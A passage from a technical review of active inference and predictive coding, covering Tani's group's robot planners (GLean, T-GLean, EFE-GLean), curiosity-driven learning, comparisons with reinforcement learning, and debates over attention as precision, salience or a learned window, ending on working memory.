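The forward model had no equivalent penalty, which makes the comparison less informative about forward models in general. Matsumoto and Tani point out that planners of this type can add penalties for jerky movements, high torque or long paths. They also discuss model-based reinforcement learning, which also plans with a learned model, and concede that a learned policy could supply the missing prior over actions. Such a policy could learn from the same 120 recordings, but they did not test this combination. The 0% is therefore the result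 for a forward model with an unconstrained search, and one with added penalties or a learned policy might have come much closer to GLean.

### Goals outside the practised region

GLean's prior keeps its plans realistic but also limits which goals they can reach. On the forked path, its plans missed the ten test goals midway between the two practised areas, although GLean planned well for new goals inside those areas.

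The network had learned that paths turn left or right at the fork. This prior made going straight so improbable that the error at the goal could not outweigh it. An ordinary path planner with a map would not have this difficulty. Matsumoto and Tani regard the restriction as sensible for an agent with limited experience, since it cannot know what will happen in places it has never visited. But it means GLean's success rates apply only to goals similar to those in its recordings.

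### Ongoing actions and other agents' goals, 2022

Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues (2022) tested how many recorded paths their network, T-GLean, needs to reach new goals within the region it was trained on. A simulated agent had to pass an obstacle and reach a point on a line behind it. The researchers trained five networks on each of four set sizes (25, 13, 7 and 4 paths) and gave each network ten new goals along the line. Performance was stable with seven or more paths, so the network could interpolate between a few examples.

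They then trained the network on both reaching and circling the obstacle. On average, the agent missed its reaching goals by about 3% of the range of goal positions. When it circled, its path deviated from the training example by a similar percentage of the range of the data. The training paths included only one lap in each direction, but the agent could keep circling beyond that.

The agent planned the shorter route around the obstacle only about half the time. Its training paths included both short and long routes to similar goals, and both satisfied its objective equally well. When Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues added a penalty for travel time, the agent chose the shorter route in more than 90% of its plans. Reinforcement learning does the same with a small penalty for every step. In both cases the designer has to specify that time matters.

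#### Inferring a goal from movement

The researchers also tested how quickly T-GLean recognises the goal of a movement it observes. Given a path to a point behind the obstacle, the network had inferred the goal's position by step 32 of 40. Circling took longer to recognise because a circle looks like an ordinary approach for the first 22 steps. The network at first kept inferring that the goal was to reach a point. Its free energy rose as the path departed from this expectation, and it eventually switched to the correct goal.

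In another test, the observed agent circled clockwise, then anticlockwise, then went to a point. The network recognised each change, although it had not been trained on agents that switch goals. Its predictions of the agent's future path were quite unstable by the end.

#### A physical humanoid

The physical humanoid robot used 14 joints in its arms and hips to place a cylinder on a platform or swing it up and down. It learned from 120 recordings of placing and 80 of swinging. To plan fast enough, it ran 100 rounds of correction at every time step, compared with 500 in the simulation. A separate vision program kept the head pointed at the cylinder, so the network received the head's two angles instead of a camera image.

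In ten placing trials, the robot left the cylinder an average of about a tenth of the range of positions from its goal, which is at most about 4 centimetres on a platform 42 centimetres wide. Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues attribute this to imprecise tracking at the far edge of the workspace. For swinging, the deviation was only 1.5%, but they measured it against the closest training movement. They did not compare the robot with any other planner.

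To test goal recognition, an experimenter moved the cylinder by hand while the robot watched. The robot recognised swinging in all five trials and placing in three of five. The experimenter had to match the robot's own timing and movements closely; otherwise, the free energy rose and the robot's inference became unreliable. With so few trials, the difference between the two actions could be partly due to chance.

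### Information gain and continuous replanning, 2025

T-GLean could replan while moving, but its cost still gave it no reason to look for information. Matsumoto, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inference with Dynamic Planning and Information Gain in Continuous Space*, therefore added the missing term. Their agent, EFE-GLean, repeats the following steps every time it moves:

1. Error regression fits the latent variables for recent steps to what the agent has sensed.
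2. Starting from this belief, the network generates 100 possible futures from its learned prior, including positions, colours and the expected outcome.
3. For each future, the network infers the posterior that it would hold if the predicted observations came true. The KL divergence between this posterior and the prior measures the information gain.
4. The agent scores each future by its information gain and its closeness to the goal, and takes the first step of the best one.

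The agent also needs to balance gathering information against reaching the goal. Matsumoto, Fujii and colleagues tied the precision of the preference to how much the 100 futures agree. The agent explores while the futures differ widely, because the preference is then imprecise and the goal counts for little, and it heads for the goal once they agree. The designers chose this rule, which replaces a fixed scale that they would otherwise have to set. Without it, the plans' scores worsened late in a trial, which could have sent the agent exploring again when it should have finished.

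#### Looking at the cue first

They tested the agent in a simulated maze like the rat's. The goal was at the end of the left or right arm, and the colour of the floor in the lower corridor showed which. The 80 training recordings contained runs to each arm, some direct and some visiting the cue first. Only half of the runs reached the goal, and those that visited the cue did no better than the rest, so the agent could not succeed simply by copying them.

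| Agent | Visited the cue | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| EFE-GLean | 96% | 94% |
| T-GLean | 0% | 60% |
| Agent that follows learned habits | 55% | 70% |

Each agent had 100 trials. T-GLean always went straight to one of the arms, as expected, because its objective contains only the error at the goal and the complexity. Its 60% success rate is close enough to the 50% expected from guessing that the difference may be luck. EFE-GLean succeeded almost twice as often as the recordings it had learned from. Earlier versions of GLean needed a tutor to demonstrate the right behaviour, but EFE-GLean found it by combining pieces of mostly uninformative examples.

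A simpler version of the maze, with four positions, shows how the selection works. The network generated 100 plans in each of 100 trials. Only about 10% of the plans had the agent look at the cue and then go to the goal, but the lowest-scoring plan did so in every trial.

#### Changing a plan on the way

In a harder version, an obstacle blocked half of the top corridor at a random place, and the agent could sense it only from nearby. After reading the cue, the agent first planned the shortest path, which sometimes ran into the obstacle. Once it sensed the obstacle, some of its imagined futures still went straight ahead and others went round, and after a few moments they all went round. The agent reached the goal in 97% of trials.

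Information gain helps only if the agent still has the information when it has to choose. To see what past observations contributed, the researchers shortened the window of recent steps that error regression uses. With 30 steps instead of 60, the agent visited the cue just as often but reached the goal in only 74% of trials, because it sometimes lost track of what the cue had shown. With a single step, it visited the cue every time but reached the goal in 36% of trials, less often than it would have by guessing, because it could no longer steer reliably round the obstacle.

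The experiments used a simulated point moving through a maze, with no robot arm or camera. Both rival agents ignore information gain by design. The study did not include a reinforcement learning agent that plans over its future beliefs, which would have a reason to visit the cue without any bonus for information gain, as the rat that counted only preferences did. Imagining 100 futures at each step takes a lot of computation, and Matsumoto, Fujii and colleagues suggest replacing the random sampling with a more direct search when an agent has to replan quickly.

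### A robot that learns from curiosity, 2026

All the agents described so far learned from recorded movements. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Theodore Tinker, Kenji Doya and Jun Tani let a simulated robot learn by trial and error. The robot looks like a truck crane and has two driven wheels, a two-jointed arm, 16 touch sensors and a 16×16-pixel camera.

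Each episode lasted up to 30 steps and started with a command, such as to push a red pillar forward or touch the top of a yellow one. Six actions, six colours and five shapes made 180 possible commands. The robot practised 60 of them, and the researchers tested it on the other 120. It received a reward for carrying out the command. A simulated tutor also named any goal the robot achieved, even if it was the wrong one.

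The robot learns a policy with Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of searching for a plan before acting. Its internal reward includes the information gain from each observation and a bonus for varied movements. The policy is trained to increase this information gain, a divergence that a forward model is trained at the same time to reduce. The robot therefore seeks out situations that its model cannot yet predict, and seeks them less as the model learns them.

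#### What curiosity added

After 60,000 episodes, ten robots with full curiosity carried out an average of 85.1% of the commands they had not been trained on. Robots with no curiosity reward carried out 41%, but reached 80.8% when the researchers doubled the training to 120,000 episodes. Curiosity therefore made learning much faster but only slightly raised the level the robots eventually reached.

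Robots that were curious about sight, touch and joint positions, but not about the tutor's words, did better than robots without curiosity and worse than robots that were curious about all four. Curiosity about the tutor's words gives a robot a reason to do things that make the tutor speak, and this may be how it learns the names of its own actions.

The size of the vocabulary had an even larger effect. With four actions, four colours and three shapes, and again a third of the commands used for training, the robots still did well on trained commands, but their success rate on untrained ones was only 29%. Each action appeared in an average of four trained commands, compared with about ten in the full vocabulary, so the robots had fewer chances to learn that "red" means the same thing whatever they have to do with the object.

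The robots did worse when the rules had exceptions. The researchers swapped the meanings of two commands, so that each called for the action the other described. The average success rate on the swapped commands was 51%, but individual robots' rates ranged from 5% to 90%.

The researchers also tested whether the robot could continue from its own predictions after a single real observation. In the example they show, a fully trained robot told to touch the top of a yellow pillar predicted the scene accurately enough to do so. With only half the training, it wandered and looked at an object that did not exist.

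#### The comparison with Soft Actor-Critic

Tinker and his co-authors compared their robot with a Soft Actor-Critic agent that had recurrent layers, which gave it a memory, but lacked their forward model. This agent did substantially worse, even after they tried various settings and kept the best results. But their own robot also learns with Soft Actor-Critic, so the comparison is between two reinforcement learning agents that differ in several ways at once.

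They suggest that the forward model explains the benefit, but say that they do not aim to show that their approach outperforms other AI methods and that learning is slow. The comparison between robots with and without curiosity is more informative because the robots differed in only one respect. It supports using a curiosity reward, which other reinforcement learning agents can also use.

### Active inference against reinforcement learning

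For years after the mountain-car simulation of 2009, most active inference agents worked on small problems with a handful of discrete states. By 2020, a few agents with deep neural networks had learned to play the video game Doom and to control simulated bodies. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) attributes the slow progress to the amount of computation that planning requires and the difficulty of choosing suitable preferences. It borrows dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, to reduce the computation, and uses a method inspired by control theory to help set the preferences.

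*AXIOM* (2025) reports the comparison that most directly favours the approach. Its agent learns simple games from the pixels on the screen. It has no neural network and describes a scene as a collection of interacting objects, using mixture models, which represent data as a blend of simple distributions. It adds components to these models as a game turns out to be more complicated. On Gameworld 10k, a set of games that allows an agent only 10,000 steps of interaction, it made better use of its experience than the model-based and model-free deep reinforcement learning agents tested against it. Its models of the games also had about a tenth as many parameters as standard ones.

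An agent that starts with the right assumptions has an advantage when training is limited to 10,000 steps. AXIOM is built on the assumption that a game consists of objects, whereas a deep network has to learn any such structure from the pixels. AXIOM's developers credit this built-in structure and argue that such models could combine the data efficiency of Bayesian methods with the flexibility of deep learning. The result is therefore good evidence for Bayesian models with structured priors, but weaker evidence for choosing actions by expected free energy, since a reward-maximising agent could use the same model of objects. It is also unclear which agent would be ahead after much longer training.

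Other recent work is about how an agent can reuse what it learned in an earlier task. Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, simulated a task in which rodents find rewards at four places in a maze, in a repeating order. The places change from one block of trials to the next, but the order does not. The upper level of their agent learns the order as an abstract cycle (A, B, C, D), the lower level navigates the maze's 105 locations, and a learned mapping connects each letter with a place. In a new block, the agent has to learn only the mapping.

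This agent outperformed an agent that picked its next place at random and active inference agents that learned a separate sequence for every block, including some that had trained on more data. All of them used the same navigation model, so the advantage must come from the upper level. Van de Maele and colleagues chose the comparison agents to isolate the value of the reusable sequence, and the test doesn't show how a reinforcement learning agent with a comparable hierarchy would have done.

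### How simple the tasks are

The success rates in these studies come from simple settings. GLean's 86% is from a task with two cubes, in a simulator that supplied exact coordinates for every block, and EFE-GLean's 97% is from a task with a point in a maze. The physical humanoid robot in the 2022 study handled a single cylinder, which a separate program tracked.

These percentages are therefore a poor guide to how well the methods would work in a factory or a home. Tani's networks are also tiny and learn from very little data. GLean's had 60 deterministic units and learned from 120 recorded movements, and the group uses such models largely to study how planning and language could develop. A fair comparison would test GLean and a current robot-learning method on the same arm, with the same recordings and goals, including some goals outside the practised region.

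## Whether attention is confidence in a signal, a choice of where to look or a learned window

Most of the agents in these tests received simple observations, such as exact coordinates or a small image of a bare table. A real camera delivers far more data than an agent can use, so the agent has to prioritise some signals. Researchers in this field use "attention" for three mechanisms. In Friston's work, it usually means the weight an agent gives to a signal it already receives. He and his colleagues also use it for choosing which signal to collect next, for example by moving the eyes. In the robots of Tani's group, attention is a movable window that shows a neural network part of an image in finer detail.

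### Attention as confidence in a signal

Much of the theory rests on a task that Michael Posner developed in the late 1970s. *Computational models of the Posner simple and choice reaction time tasks* describes one version. Participants keep their eyes on the centre of a screen, where a cue appears. An arrow means they should attend to the left or the right, and a plus sign means they should divide their attention between the two. After a varying delay, a target appears on one side and they press a key as fast as they can. People respond faster when the arrow has pointed to the correct side, even though their eyes have not moved.

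Feldman and Friston (2010), in *Attention, Uncertainty, and Free-Energy*, simulated an observer that does this task by predictive coding. In their model, the precision of a signal depends on the state of the world, so the observer has to infer how reliable each signal is as well as what caused it. When an arrow points left, the observer infers that signals from the left will be precise and gives more weight to prediction errors from that side.

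The updating rule from the thermometer example explains why this speeds up a response. Suppose the observer's estimate runs from 0 (no target) to 1 (target) and starts at 0 with a prior precision of 1. A target appears, the signal jumps to 1, and the observer presses the key when the estimate reaches 0.4. The precisions in the table are illustrative and the time units are arbitrary.

| Cue | Precision of the signal | Where the estimate settles | Time to reach 0.4 |
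|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow to the target's side | 4 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Plus sign | 2 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Arrow to the other side | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If the precision on the neglected side fell to 0.5, the estimate would settle at 0.33 and the observer would miss the target. High precision can also cause false alarms. A random flicker of strength 0.6 would push the estimate to 0.48 on the cued side, enough for a false alarm, but only to 0.30 on the other side. Feldman and Friston's simulated responses showed a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy. When an attended and an unattended stimulus appeared together, they competed and the attended one had the advantage, as in experiments on the visual cortex.

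*Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference* compares precision with the gain of a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. In the thermometer example, the gain is 2/3, so the estimate moves two thirds of the way from 20 to 26 degrees.

Response times alone cannot confirm this account. Ransom and Fazelpour, in *Three Problems for the Predictive Coding Theory of Attention*, point out that the arrow should raise both the weight of errors from the cued side and the prior probability that a target will appear there. The higher prior alone would speed up the response. If the estimate in the example started at 0.3, with a prior mean of 0.3 and a signal precision of only 1, it would reach 0.4 in 0.17 units, almost as fast as it did with a precision of 4.

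Brown and Friston (2013), in *The functional anatomy of attention*, therefore looked for the change in weighting itself. They used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields of brain activity, and compared models of the recordings. The models included superficial pyramidal cells, which they assumed signal prediction errors. The comparison made it almost certain that differences in the gain of these cells contributed to the responses. This is better evidence than reaction times, but any theory in which attention amplifies signals would also predict a change in gain, so the recordings do not show that the gain represents an estimate of reliability.

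In predictive coding, a well-predicted stimulus should produce little prediction error, yet some brain responses to highly predictable objects do not shrink. Ransom, Fazelpour and colleagues (2020), in *Affect-biased attention and predictive processing*, explain that supporters attribute this to attention, which raises precision and so amplifies whatever error remains. A modeller who can choose any precision can fit either a larger or a smaller response, so the explanation is hard to test by the size of the response alone. But precision also affects timing. In the example, the estimate approaches its final value 2.5 times as fast with a precision of 4 as with a precision of 1, so an amplified response that was no faster would count against the theory.

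### Turning down the senses in order to move

In active inference, an agent moves by predicting the sensations of a movement it has not yet made, but its senses show that it is still. *An Investigation of the Free Energy Principle for Emotion Recognition* asks why the agent does not simply correct the prediction. The proposed answer is sensory attenuation, in which the agent briefly lowers the precision of its own sensory feedback.

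Suppose an elbow is at 60 degrees and the agent expects 90 degrees with a precision of 1. If the sensed angle has a precision of 2, the agent's estimate settles at 70, and the spinal reflex has a difference of only 10 degrees to act on. If the agent lowers the sensory precision to 0.1, the estimate settles at about 87 and the difference grows to about 27 degrees, which produces a stronger movement as long as the reflex keeps its normal strength. Without this attenuation, the sensory evidence might also weaken the intention to move, since persistent errors gradually change the prior.

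People feel touch less on a finger they are about to move. In *Mere Expectation to Move Causes Attenuation of Sensory Signals*, participants heard three tones and then saw a signal to lift either the left or the right index finger, with equal probability. They compared an electrical stimulus on the right index finger with one on the left little finger. At the start of a right-finger movement, the stimulus on the right finger had to be about twice as strong as at rest to feel equal to the other. It had to be 68% stronger than at rest when it came 50 milliseconds before the signal, roughly 350 milliseconds before the movement. Signals to move the left index finger did not affect sensation in the right one.

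The movement therefore cannot have caused the attenuation. The participants did not yet know which finger they would move, so the attenuation probably acted on a sensation that the brain was still processing when the signal arrived. The result fits the theory's claim that attenuation comes before movement, but it does not show that attenuation is necessary for movement.

Idei, Ohata and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle*, asked whether an agent could learn sensory attenuation. They trained a PV-RNN on recordings of a robot that made a random movement and then returned to a set posture, every 20 time steps. In 24 recordings, a red object moved with the robot's hand. In another 24, the robot made the same movements but the object moved independently. The network had separate areas for joint angles and for the object's position, an association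 area above them, and an executive area at the top whose state stayed constant over each stretch of prediction.

After training, the robot acted for 200 steps with its network's weights fixed. For the first 100 steps, it moved the object itself, and the two sensory areas barely adjusted their beliefs. When the object began to move independently, the state of the executive area jumped and the sensory areas responded much more strongly. Across ten networks with different starting weights, the sensory areas changed their beliefs less, and had tighter priors, when the robot moved the object (p < 0.01 for both).

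When the robot's own movement determines both the joint angles and the object's position, the association area can represent that single cause. The sensory areas have nothing to add, so the standard deviations of their priors shrink to near zero, which reduces the weight given to prediction errors. When the object moves independently, there are two causes, and each sensory area has to track its own.

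Idei and colleagues' network raises the precision of the prior, whereas the earlier theory lowers the precision of sensory errors. The effect on a single estimate can be the same. In the thermometer example, either cutting the sensory precision from 2 to 0.5 or raising the prior precision from 1 to 4 would reduce the gain from 2/3 to 1/3.

The two accounts also explain different things. In the earlier one, an agent must attenuate its senses to move at all. Idei and colleagues' robot moved just as much without attenuation, when the object was independent, so their experiment does not test that claim. They argue that the earlier theory conflates the difference between self-produced and external sensations with the general dulling of sensation during movement.

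Attenuation emerged from training in the sense that nothing in the network's equations guaranteed it. With a small meta-prior in the sensory areas, the network fitted its training data better but didn't develop proper attenuation. Removing neurons from the association or executive area also weakened the effect. Still, the designers provided the hierarchy and the two clearly different kinds of experience. Idei and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people felt their own touch as weaker when a finger pressed a button, but as stronger when there was no contact. Attenuation may therefore depend on details that their simulated robot could not represent because it had no sense of touch.

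### Drifting from the senses to imagination

If attention is precision, losing concentration should resemble a drop in the weight given to sensory input. Oyama and Tani (2024) tested this idea in *Modeling Autonomous Shifts Between Focus State and Mind-Wandering* with a PV-RNN whose meta-prior switched between a low value, which favours sensory input, and a high one, which favours the network's own predictions.

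The network learned from 80 sequences, each mixing two repeating patterns with periods of 40 and 27 steps. After each cycle, the sequence had a 40% chance of switching to the other pattern. When it ran freely, the trained network switched 38–43% of the time. The test presented only one of the patterns, so the network could either follow it or drift into the sequence of patterns it had learned.

Oyama and Tani wrote the switching rule, which works like the one in the humanoid robot whose arms a person moved. When the average error over the last 300 steps falls towards 0.1, the meta-prior is likely to jump to a value 100,000 times as high. When the error rises towards 0.5, the meta-prior is likely to drop back. With the low value, the network reproduced the pattern on the screen with an average error below 0.03. With the high value, it began to generate the other pattern and lost its place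 in the one on the screen, so the error rose until the rule restored the low value.

A "temperature" setting determines how strictly the program applies the thresholds. At 0.01, the value in the main example, an average error of 0.12 gives a 12% chance of leaving the focused state at each check, and an error of 0.08 gives an 88% chance. The network left the focused state about 1.2 times per 1,000 steps, and more often at higher temperatures.

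The shifts were autonomous in that nobody intervened during the test. But the cycle follows almost directly from the rule, since a small error triggers a setting that makes the error grow. The network learned what to imagine during training, but the designers' rule determined when it would do so. Oyama and Tani based the rule on the finding that people's minds wander during easy, predictable tasks. They note that this also happens during very difficult tasks, which the rule cannot reproduce because a large error always pushes the network back towards focus. Their model does not include the moment when a person notices that their mind has wandered.

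### Choosing where to look

Precision determines how much an observation counts once it arrives, but an agent can also choose which observation to get. *A World Unto Itself* separates these two meanings of attention, treating precision as a property of the sensory data and salience as how far an act of sampling would reduce the agent's uncertainty. Iennaco (2026), in a critical review of predictive accounts of attention, cites Thomas Parr and Friston for the view that salience depends on the epistemic value of an action, not merely on the stimulus. A flashing light would not be salient in this sense to an agent that could learn nothing from it.

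For example, an agent might be in a kitchen or a garage, with equal probability. It can glance at one corner, where a kitchen usually has a fridge and a garage a workbench, and the glance identifies the room correctly 90% of the time. Before looking, the agent considers the two readings equally likely, an uncertainty of ln 2 = 0.693 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). Even if it knew which room it was in, the reading would still be uncertain by

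−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325

The difference, 0.37 nats, is the expected information gain. Glancing at a ceiling that looks the same in both rooms has an expected gain of 0 nats, because the reading would be equally likely in either room.

| Glance | Chance of a correct reading | Expected information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 50% | 0 |
| Dark corner | 60% | 0.02 |
| Corner with the fridge or workbench | 90% | 0.37 |
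| Sign on the door | 100% | 0.69 |

The table also shows how salience depends on precision. Switching on a lamp makes the agent's reading of the dark corner more reliable, so looking there becomes more informative. But salience can fall while precision stays high. Once the agent has read the sign, it still sees the corner clearly, but another look would tell it nothing new about the room. If it has instead looked at the corner once and is 90% sure of the room, a second, independent glance of the same quality has an expected information gain of only 0.15 nats.

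Berk Mirza and colleagues (2016) applied this principle to an agent that had to identify a scene from pictures in four quadrants, seeing only one quadrant at a time. The scene depended on how the pictures were arranged, so the agent had to combine several glances. It chose where to look by expected free energy, which favours the quadrants that best distinguish between the scenes still possible. As in the maze with the cue, the agent already had a model of every scene. The simulation shows that using expected free energy can produce a sensible pattern of looking, but not that an agent could learn such a model from raw images. EFE-GLean, the maze agent from Tani's group, also attends in this sense when it goes to read the colour of the floor.

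An animal with moving eyes needs both to weight sensory signals by their precision and to choose where to look. *Reclaiming saliency* proposes that the brain coordinates the two rhythmically, possibly at the frequency of its theta waves (a few cycles per second). The eyes would jump when sensory precision is lowest, which would also explain why people do not notice the blur as their eyes move. The proposal links the choice of where to look to the reduction in sensory precision before movement.

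### A window that follows the hand

Jung and colleagues' block-stacking robot had a fixed camera, and its network moved a window over the image. Three numbers set the window's scale and its horizontal and vertical position. The network computed them from the lowest layers of its movement pathways, which also produced the predicted joint angles.

Both streams of the network receive 32×32 pixels, half the original resolution, but the ventral stream's pixels cover only the window. A window half as wide as the image therefore shows every original pixel. A component called a spatial transformer crops and rescales the image in a way that lets prediction errors flow back and adjust the three numbers. (It has nothing to do with the transformers in language models.)

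At each step, the network pastes its sharp prediction of the window's contents into its blurred prediction of the whole scene, then uses the same three numbers to crop the next image. In the predicted sequences, the window followed the gripper, even though nobody had labelled it in the training recordings. Jung and colleagues liken this to smooth pursuit, in which a primate's eyes follow a moving object. The eye accelerates to reduce retinal slip, the difference between its velocity and the target's. They suggest that the network moved its window to reduce a comparable error in the image.

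The designers had already built much of this behaviour into the network. They steered the window from the movement pathways, which have to predict where the arm is going. Placing the window on moving detail also lowers the training loss. If two neighbouring pixels at the edge of the gripper have values of −1 and 1, a blurred prediction gives both a value of 0, which is a squared error of 1 on each. On a plain tabletop, where neighbouring pixels are alike, blurring adds no error. The network can take stationary objects with fine detail from its image memory, so a sharp prediction helps most at the moving gripper.

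The network learned during training to move the window with the gripper, but the task left few better options. Jung and colleagues judged the tracking by inspecting examples and did not measure how closely the window followed the gripper. They tested versions of the network without the image memory and without random initial states, but none without the window, so their paper cannot show how much attention contributed to the robot's plans.

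The language study by Vijayaraghavan and colleagues provides part of the missing test. Their network has a similar window, which moved towards the gripper and the object as the gripper approached. They compared it with a version trained from scratch without the window, using five random seeds. Both versions kept the visual working memories and learned 32 of the 40 possible instructions. The errors in the table measure how far the predicted images and joint angles were from the recorded ones.

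| Test | Image error with window | Image error without | Joint error with window | Joint error without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New object positions | 0.0196 | 0.0480 | 0.0110 | 0.0154 |
| New combinations of words | 0.0249 | 0.0657 | 0.0117 | 0.0169 |

Without the window, the image error was about two and a half times as large. The joint error rose by about 40%, but for new combinations of words its standard deviation without the window was 0.0075, which is larger than the difference between the two versions. The window therefore clearly improved the predicted images, but how much it improved the movements is less certain.

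Removing the window also removes the network's only close-up view, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of learning where to place the window. A fairer test of learned attention would keep the window but fix it in one place, or let a simple tracking program move it with the gripper. If the tracking program did equally well, the advantage would come from the extra detail.

### How this differs from attention in transformers

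"Attention" has another meaning in transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as fragments of words or patches of an image. It learns to compute two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key. It compares a token's query with the keys, turns the matches into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the information in the tokens.

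| Mechanism | What the agent weights or selects | What determines the weight or choice |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Prediction errors | Estimated reliability |
| Salience | The next observation | Expected reduction in uncertainty |
| Attention window | One patch of the image | Learned output of the movement pathways |
| Transformer attention | Tokens already in the input | Match between query and key |

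Precision has a statistical meaning, so an observer can check it by measuring how much the signal varies. A transformer's attention weight has no such meaning because it depends on how well a token's key matches the query. A noisy token can therefore get a high weight, though training may teach the network to give unreliable tokens less weight. Precision also scales the difference between a signal and its prediction, while a transformer uses its weights to average the tokens' content.

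Salience differs more from a transformer's attention, because it concerns data the agent does not yet have. A transformer's attention works on input it has already received. To get more data, the surrounding system has to take an action, such as moving a camera, and something has to score that action.

The learned window is closest to transformer attention, since both select parts of an existing input and learn to do so by backpropagation. But the window is a single rectangle, so it can't follow the gripper and a distant block in detail at the same time unless it grows to include everything in between. A transformer can give weight to several separate patches, and usually computes many such weightings in parallel. The window saves computation, though, because the ventral stream processes only the selected patch, whereas a standard transformer compares every token with every other.

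### Attention that people choose or cannot help

The theorists who make the strongest claims for precision hold that the brain does nothing but minimise prediction error. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy defends this view in *The Predictive Mind* (2013), where he treats attention as nothing more than optimising precision. Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole argue in *Attention in the predictive mind* (2017) that this account leaves out some voluntary attention.

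Their main case is an experiment that Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen published in 1975. Participants watched two films shown on top of each other, one of a hand-clapping game and the other of a ball game. They could easily follow either film and switch between them at will, but could hardly follow both at once.

Ransom and colleagues first show that the size of the prediction error cannot explain this. Someone who follows the hand game expects it, so the ball game produces more error, yet the person ignores it. Attention can't go to the smallest error either, because surprising events would then turn attention away. The theory therefore has to appeal to precision. But the two films are equally clear, and the viewer has no reason to expect otherwise. Precision in this theory is an objective feature of a signal in a given context, which the brain tries to estimate. Deciding to switch films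 doesn't change the films, so the brain has no reason to weight them differently.

Hohwy argues that voluntary attention is partly an action. People expect their actions to make a signal more precise, as when someone points a lamp at some beans to count them. Ransom and colleagues reply that a viewer attending to one of two films does nothing comparable to the films. Hohwy holds that the viewer intervenes on the signals inside the brain, but this does not explain why the viewer picks one film over the other.

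An agent's designer can fill this gap. Oyama and Tani describe a model by Lars Sandved-Smith and colleagues (2021) in which the focus of attention is itself a hidden state that sets the precision of the level below. The agent infers this state and changes it through mental actions, which it selects by minimising expected free energy. If such an agent preferred to report the number of passes in the ball game, it could choose to give that film more weight. Its preference would then set the precision, even though it had not learned that the ball film was more reliable.

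Ransom and Fazelpour raise a related problem about searching for an object, such as lost keys. If the brain predicts "this is my key ring" and amplifies errors for that prediction, everything that is not the key ring produces a large error and should attract attention. Hohwy replies that weights have to add up to 1, so raising the weight on the keys' features lowers the weight on everything else. Carolyn Dicey Jennings suggests that the brain tests two hypotheses, "this is the object" and "this is not the object". Errors for the second hypothesis are rarer, and so more precise.

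Ransom and Fazelpour argue against Hohwy that an error always belongs to a particular prediction, so there is no separate "red" or "key-shaped" signal to amplify. Fazelpour adds that if some other process decides what is relevant to the task and sets the weights, expected precision explains very little. This is a fair criticism of the theory as an explanation of search, but it matters less for a robot, whose designer can build feature detectors and weight them by the task.

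In the other hard case, a person walks past a house where an aggressive Doberman is in the yard one day in twenty. They always watch the yard, although they do not expect to see the dog. Hohwy answers that they look because they are uncertain when the dog will appear. If they knew it came out exactly every twentieth day, they would have no reason to look on the other nineteen. He also allows that people can learn that missing a danger is harmful, and so become biased towards false alarms.

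Ransom and colleagues (2020) extend the point to all stimuli that attract attention because they are associated with reward or punishment. They examine three attempts to explain such cases within the theory, including one that links emotion to how fast free energy is changing, and conclude that none succeeds. They attribute the problem to the theory's attempt to do without cost functions, which measure how bad each outcome is.

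The full version of active inference has something very similar, because its agents have preferences as well as precisions. Suppose the walker can glance at either the yard or the scene from the earlier example, where a glance gives an expected 0.37 nats of information. Even a perfect view of the yard gives only 0.20 nats, because the walker is already 95% sure that the dog is not there. If only information mattered, the walker would look at the other scene. But suppose the walker's preferences are 0.99 for staying calm and 0.01 for being startled, and seeing the dog in time prevents the shock.

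| Glance | Minus expected log preference | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | 0.01 | 0.20 | −0.19 |
| Other scene | 0.24 | 0.37 | −0.13 |

The yard now has the lower expected free energy, so the walker looks there. Active inference can therefore explain the Doberman case, but only by using preferences and salience as well as precision, which Hohwy's "nothing but" claim rules out. Ransom and colleagues suggest that Bayesian decision theory, which has explicit costs, may explain such cases better. With the same numbers as costs, it would also have the walker look at the yard, because a glance there avoids an expected loss of 0.23 and a glance at the other scene avoids none.

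## Whether working memory follows from inference or has to be built in

Working memory is the ability to hold information for a short time and use it. The maze agent EFE-GLean sometimes forgot what the cue had shown when it had only a short window of past observations. On Friston's account, an agent that infers the state of the world needs no separate component for working memory, because a belief can outlast the observation that produced it. Tani's group has given its robots separate image stores and measured the effect of removing them.

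### Memory as a lasting belief

In 2017, Thomas Parr and Friston modelled a task in which a participant sees a cue, waits, and then responds according to the cue. Their hierarchical model has a lower level that tracks events from moment to moment and a higher level whose states change slowly, so the agent's belief about those slower states can keep the content of the cue during the wait. Precision controls how readily new observations change that belief.

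For example, suppose a cue raises an agent's belief that the target is on the left to 0.95. A blank screen is equally probable whichever side the target is on, so Bayes' rule doesn't change the belief during the delay. Only the transition table, B, can weaken it. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance at each step that the target switches sides, its belief is still 0.87 after ten blank steps. If it thinks the chance is 20%, the belief falls to 0.50 and the agent forgets the cue. A higher level can hold the cue for longer because its states have fewer chances to change. If the target's side can switch only once in every five steps, with a 20% chance each time, the belief after ten steps is 0.66.

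Forgetting is reasonable for an agent in a world that changes quickly, since old information is of little use there. But this means its memory lasts only if its model already contains a state that changes slowly enough.

Suppose a distracting flash appears on the right during the delay, and the agent considers such a flash nine times as probable if the target is on the right. Precision acts as an exponent on this ratio, so a precision of 0.25 reduces it to 9^0.25, or about 1.7.

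| Precision of the flash | Ratio in favour of "right" | Belief in "left" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 81 | 0.19 |

New information replaces the memory only if the agent gives it high precision. The agent therefore uses precision for both attention and memory. It has to raise precision for a new instruction and lower it for a distraction, so it also needs a way to tell the two apart.

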